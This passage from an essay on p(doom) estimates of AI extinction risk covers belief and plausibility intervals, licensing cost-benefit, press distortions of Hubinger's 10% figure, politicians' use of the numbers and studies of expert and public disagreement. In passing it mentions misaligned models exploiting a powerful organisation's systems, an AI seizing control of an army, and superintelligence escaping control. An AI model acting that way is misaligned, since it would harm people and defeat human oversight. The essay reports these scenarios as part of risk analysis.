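- **[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]** gives 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%. Belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

The expert with no ignorance treats catastrophe as pure chance, with the same 25% probability as drawing a heart from a full pack of cards. The other expert also arrives at 25% but knows almost nothing, assigning 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to safety and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. This second estimate is fragile, because moving just 0.001 from safety to catastrophe would raise it to 50%. It also depends on Lohn's formula. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would instead give 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%.

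Lohn applies this to FRI's debate, in which the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. In theory, both groups could have assigned the same belief, 0.0005, to catastrophe and disagreed only about the case against it and how much they didn't know. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Lohn doubts this happened, because the concerned group found some of the arguments for catastrophe much more convincing than the sceptics did. But FRI's questions didn't measure ignorance, so nobody can work out the groups' real triplets.

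How we treat ignorance matters even more when we combine several opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20% certain. The result depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is disbelief and how much is ignorance.

| What the rest of each opinion means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
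| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If one expert assigns a weight of 0.15 to catastrophe and another assigns 0.2, their combined belief depends on what the rest of each expert's weight represents. If it represents ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The unknown share falls to 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, and belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. If the rest is assigned to safety, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

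Both rules assume that each expert adds new evidence. Experts on AI risk have often read the same arguments, and combining their estimates this way would count those arguments twice. For such cases, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give very different results, some of them paradoxical, and that no rule is right for every case. He also concedes that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts might estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. His main aim is clearer communication, and he accepts that probability may sometimes be the better tool. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

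A Bayesian would answer that the government still needs a rule for turning the interval into a decision. Suppose it is considering a measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, and it relies on the expert whose belief is 0.1% and whose plausibility is 99.7%. If the government acts on belief, it will reject the measure and wait for evidence that may come too late. If it acts on plausibility, it will adopt the measure, but it will also have to guard against everything else that nobody can rule out. It could choose a point in between, but that is the same as choosing a probability. For example, the point a quarter of the way from belief to plausibility is 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.996, or 25%.

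The interval is still useful because it shows how much there is to learn. A government advised by the expert with no ignorance has nothing to gain from more research. One advised by the other expert might do well to fund research first, if the decision can wait. Lohn also expects that admitting ignorance may produce alarmingly high plausibility figures and lead to stronger action on AI, which is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

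### When do 1% and 20% lead to the same decision?

Some arguments for action depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute for mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the initial risk is 1% or 20%, but the 0.1-point reduction itself still has to be justified.

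The starting figure matters when a measure removes a share of the risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a licence for the largest AI training runs. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and valuing each life at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The licence is worth having if

risk × share of the risk removed × $8,000 trillion > cost of the licence

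The table shows the result for some invented costs and effects.

| Cost of the licence | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.125% | Yes | Yes |
| $40 trillion | 10% | 5% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | None, or it adds to the risk | – | No | No |

People who estimate the risk at 1% and at 20% should therefore agree about a licence that is cheap and effective, and about one that doesn't work. They should disagree about one that is very expensive or only slightly effective. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that 2% and 17% justify much the same policy, reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. That argument is right only if a government can do so at a reasonable cost, and it doesn't extend to much lower estimates.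 At 0.01%, the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor compare with 1%, even the licence in the top row isn't worthwhile.

Some people would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. If that made the loss a thousand times larger, the $40 trillion licence would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.005%, and people who put the risk at 1% would again agree with people who put it at 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. If the loss were large enough, extinction risk would always be everyone's first priority. A reader answered that small probabilities of disaster can still deserve attention, since nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a critical part of a nuclear power station will break.

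A low estimate can also depend on the policy that a government is considering, as another of Hanania's readers pointed out. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction without a licence and no chance with one, and is 95% sure that the government will introduce the licence. Her p(doom) is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. If the government takes her 1% as a reason not to introduce the licence, her estimate of the risk rises to 20%. The government should have asked her for two conditional forecasts, one with the licence and one without.

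Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction from AI were negligible. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they argue that people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings are counterproductive for AI safety. They agree with the AI safety community that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes such as pandemics and large-scale cyberattacks, which AI can make worse. In 2019, an international panel warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, which would be at most about $16 billion a year worldwide.

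That recommendation had far better evidence behind it than any p(doom) estimate, and governments still didn't follow it. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have proposed ways to prepare for pandemics, and governments never carried out most of the proposals. Better-grounded numbers may therefore help policymakers less than either side of this dispute hopes.

Pandemic preparation is easy to support whether someone puts the risk from AI at 1% or 20%, because it is worthwhile even if AI poses no risk. But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers added that a policy should also do enough good if the risk is high. Stocks of vaccines and masks would help against a virus designed with AI, but not against an AI system that had taken control of an army. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would support the preparation and still want the licence.

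## How do public, political and expert debates use the numbers?

Few people outside the forums and forecasting groups weigh the cost of a licence against its effect on the risk. Millions first heard of p(doom) in September 2026, from a short post on X that newspapers and politicians repeated for weeks. Many of these reports and statements changed the number, its deadline or the name of the person who gave it.

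### From a post to the headlines

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had helped to train new models there and, earlier, at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* contain no percentage.

Evan Hubinger replied within minutes. He agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

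Hubinger's estimate is fairly complete by forum standards. It specifies the outcome (the death of all humans), the deadline (about September 2036) and the kind of system responsible, but it gives no upper limit or reasoning. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger had not explained how AI would wipe people out.

Several reports named or described the speaker incorrectly. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes the figure to Coxon in the headline but to Hubinger in the text. L'Express also attributes it to Coxon. Briefly's *Shut It Down* names Hubinger but calls him a former Anthropic employee, although he still works there.

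The 10% that caused the alarm was Hubinger's, but Coxon did give a similar figure a day after Chen's headline. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports, in paraphrase, that on 11 September he put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get the problem under control. This is a conditional forecast. If Coxon thought the companies equally likely to act or not, and believed that acting would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 5%.

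Other reports treated the two men's deadlines as the same. Coxon's "end of the decade" means 2030 at the latest, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the right deadline in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so moving the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the estimate. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal text, names Hubinger and gives his deadline correctly.

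The ">" often disappeared too. Hubinger gave a lower bound, which is consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%, but Chen's headline and L'Express reported a plain 10%. One Axios article weakened it to a "non-zero chance", which even Claire, the sceptic in FRI's debate who put the risk at one in a billion, could accept. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. Unlike Hubinger's figure, a football team's odds can be compared with decades of earlier seasons and checked within months.

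Tom's Hardware and the L.A. Times left out Hubinger's remark that present models pose little risk, while GDN Online and Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* kept it. Without the remark, readers may think the risk he described comes from the chatbots they already use. Coxon likewise said on CNN that there was no risk of extinction right now, because the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

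### Witnesses and experts

Coxon and Hubinger know what people at AI companies believe, which is different from knowing whether those beliefs are true. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that the media too rarely make this distinction. He thinks Coxon can testify to what his colleagues were thinking, but considers some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

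Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who also leads a team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned about "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". That category is wider than Hubinger's, so the two statements don't support the same number.

The Axios article called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said members of Congress should read them. It argued that it would be reckless to dismiss people who have seen models the public hasn't. Their access to these models is a good reason to listen to them about how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to adopt Hubinger's 10%, because his estimate concerns a superintelligence that nobody has built.

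Critics also questioned the motive. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be publicity. Coxon had denied this in advance. A proven commercial motive would make the testimony less reliable, but it would not show that the risk is low.

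Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to expressing the risk as a number. He says that when the head of alignment science says "10%", most non-technical people, including journalists, assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that nobody has measured it, but she overstates her case in saying that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's and that combining them adds nothing. On the XPT questions that FRI could check, the participants were far more accurate than the public, and their median forecast was more accurate still. Her argument holds without those claims, because neither result shows that anyone can forecast extinction.

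### Amodei and Hinton on the public lists

Numbers lose more of their context when somebody lists them. In 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include futures in which people survive. Shendruk's table lists him at 10–25% under a definition that covers only human extinction, so it may greatly overstate his estimate of that risk.

A year later, Amodei resisted giving a number. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* reports that he disliked making the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of disaster was very low if the industry and governments took the right path and could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they took the wrong one.

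This is a reason to give two conditional forecasts, but an overall figure is still possible. Suppose the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. The overall risk is then about 25% if the wrong path is 60% likely, and about 6% if that path is 10% likely. To choose between these figures, Amodei would have to forecast his own company's decisions, which he helps make. A list of estimates has no room for these details, so his 25% will probably stay on it.

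Lists of AI risk estimates give different figures for Geoffrey Hinton. Growiec and Prettner, who took their values from a page run by the campaign group PauseAI, put him at about 50%, while Axios gives 10–20%. In a recent BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The 50% figure is close to his own impression in 2024, before he allowed for other people's views, and 10–20% is his estimate after doing so. A reader who didn't know this and saw the three figures in that order might think he had become much less worried.

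Some entries in these lists contain hardly any information. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at ">0%", which is true of everyone who isn't completely certain that humanity will survive. The lists show that several prominent people in AI take the danger seriously and that they disagree widely, but they are much less useful for comparing one person with another.

Growiec and Prettner note that company leaders who put the risk at 10–25% are still building AI as fast as they can. Their estimates and their actions can be consistent. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. An executive who thinks the risk is 25% if his company takes part and 30% if it leaves the race to others has a reason to continue. Disputing this reason requires both numbers, but the lists of estimates give at most one of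 them.

### Politicians

On 6 December 2023, the US Senate held a closed forum on the long-term risks of AI and on "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking every participant for their p(doom). Their answers varied widely, and some declined to give one. One participant called it "kind of surreal".

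That account comes from unnamed people who were in the room. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up, but wouldn't give a number. He said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* quotes Senator Todd Young as saying it would be easy to sort the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". A probability avoids that simple division, but one number from each guest gives a senator little help in writing laws. Schumer could have learned more by choosing a bill and asking each guest to estimate the risk with and without it.

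In September 2026, politicians mostly used the numbers as a warning. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". He had already written to AI companies in August to ask them to pause, and then introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Hubinger's figure therefore didn't cause Sanders's campaign, though it may have won him a larger audience.

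The economist Noah Smith told Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that Shapira and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in AI policy because they spoke to policymakers as if they were on the forum LessWrong. The events of September are partial evidence against him. The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, some of them by legislators who had largely avoided regulating AI. But attention is easier to win than legislation, and Coxon's post, which drew most of the attention, didn't include a probability.

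### Safety reports and thresholds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in the same week that depend on checks of AI systems. According to the L.A. Times, one sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither bill requires anyone to estimate p(doom), since auditors need a standard that a company can meet or fail to meet.

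AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds for the same reason. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the company is supposed to add certain safeguards before release. Testers can look for the ability directly, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can agree with someone who puts it at 20% that a model has reached the threshold. They may still disagree about whether the threshold is in the right place. A threshold also doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are working.

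Anthropic's risk assessment of August 2026 describes risk in words, whereas Hubinger gave a percentage. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reports that the company saw a "low" risk of its models becoming misaligned in a way that let them exploit a powerful organisation's systems. The company gave a similar rating to the risk that AI would carry out research by itself and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it was less confident of this than before.

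The assessment doesn't contradict Hubinger. He was thinking of future systems, and he cited the company's risk report when he said that present models were safe enough. But "low" is as vague as "serious possibility", the phrase Sherman Kent's analysts used, so readers can't tell how much the company's loss of confidence should change their own views.

### Risk, uncertainty and the purpose of a forecast

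Scholars of international relations often distinguish risk from uncertainty, as economists have done since Frank Knight's work in the 1920s. Risk means that past cases give a known distribution, as they do for lotteries or car accidents, while uncertainty means that there are no cases from which to build one. On this view, human extinction from AI belongs under uncertainty, and a p(doom) makes it look like a measured risk.

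A Bayesian would reply that a credence doesn't require a known distribution. The objection is therefore mainly to what people infer from a percentage when they don't know where it came from.

A related objection is that controlling AI systems more capable than people may be a permanent task, as keeping an army under civilian control is for a state. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the risk as a technical fault and expect p(doom) to fall to nearly zero once researchers solve alignment.

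Harford thinks the most common purpose of forecasts is small talk. People also make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early 20th century, had little success with a method based on Newton's physics, but advertised the forecasts that came true. A prediction can also change how its audience behaves. In a story Harford retells, King Louis XI planned to execute his astrologer and asked him to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

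Some forecasts, such as those for weather and traffic, help people make decisions. But Harford warns that forecasters can produce an accurate number for the wrong question. A large maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power in great detail but did not ask whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew p(doom) was exactly 10% would still need to know whether to guard against engineered viruses, rogue AI agents or something else.

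Harford describes a project that tries to make the numbers more useful, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Philip Tetlock is involved. It uses AI systems to forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

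The project's main advantage is that people will be able to check its forecasts of smaller disasters. But a good record on those would be limited evidence that its forecasts of the largest disasters are accurate, since these would kill about 800,000 times as many people.

### What experts say when they give reasons

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) help explain how a number from this small community could spread so widely. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities both recruit new members and produce the claims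 that members take into companies, universities and government.

Bates's 1.6%, which he produced for a prize contest, fits this description well. But Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community, so they don't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics. Describing how people came to believe something also doesn't show that they are wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues more cautiously that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

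More evidence about AI would do little to settle the disagreement about AI risk if it were mainly between communities with different morals. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and heads of technology companies. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made between April 2018 and March 2026 and to sort the premises into five types.

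The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent in 82% of the pairs. Koçak and colleagues then used the models to search for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

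| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-fifths of what the speakers said but two-thirds of their root disagreements. Facts and values made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, at opposite ends of the public lists, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

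Optimists in the study tended to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tended to see it as a process whose results nobody can fully foresee. According to Growiec and Prettner, Severin Field's survey of experts found a similar division between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. In FRI's long debate, too, the disagreement seemed to come much more from different expectations about how AI will develop than from different morals.

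The podcast study has limits. Two human reviewers checked what the speakers had argued and had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments, but the shares in the table also depend on how the models classified the disagreements. The guests were also interviewed separately by a friendly host, so they didn't have to defend their values against each other. Legislators, who must decide who bears the burden of a restriction, may well disagree about values more than the guests do.

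In other debates about AI, people disagree for different reasons. When guests talked about jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements. When they talked about AI companions, they argued more about values and about what counts as a real relationship, though that sample was small. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes over forecasts and causes could become disputes over identity, which evidence would no longer settle. Isaac King similarly complains that some people already use a high p(doom) as a badge.

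### The public

Pollsters often ask the public about priorities instead of probabilities. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement, which many AI researchers and company heads had signed two months earlier, continued "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Among the voters, 70% agreed. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did.

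Neither result measures p(doom), because a voter who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with the statement. Both polls came well before the alarm of September 2026, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. LEAP's repeated survey of the public, which collects probability estimates, is better suited to detecting such a change.

Some people's estimates can change within an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and then took questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose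 from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest kept them the same.

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

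(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.)

The groups had similar estimates beforehand, so the people who knew least ended up the most worried, as one would expect if estimates based on little evidence change easily. These newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. By contrast, FRI's well-prepared sceptics had hardly changed their estimates after two months of debate.

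The fall among the experts is weak evidence because it came from two people. The rise among the others is more reliable, but the audience was self-selected, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves, and it had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard an equally good talk by a sceptic. Such a talk might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Nobody polled the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

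### The debates compared

The table below compares the debates roughly, and many journalists, politicians and forum members don't fit it. Shapira, for example, congratulated Smith because rationalists celebrate changing one's mind, but he also made the size of Smith's change his headline.

| Debate | What counts as a good contribution | How people treat a change of mind | What they use a number for |
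|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist and effective altruist forums | An argument with clear premises and a stated credence | They praise it, and some writers date their revisions | Comparing beliefs and finding the source of a disagreement |
| Forecasting tournaments and panels | An accurate forecast on a question that somebody can settle | They expect it whenever there is new evidence | Measuring skill and combining opinions |
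| The press | A striking claim or rebuttal from someone with inside knowledge or authority | A large change is a story in itself | Showing how worried insiders are |
| Politics | A reason to support or oppose a particular measure | Politicians who never state a number have none to revise | Raising the alarm, or asking witnesses where they stand |
| Company safety reports | Evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability | A new report can revise an earlier rating or admit less confidence in it | Usually nothing, since ratings such as "low" and capability thresholds take its place |
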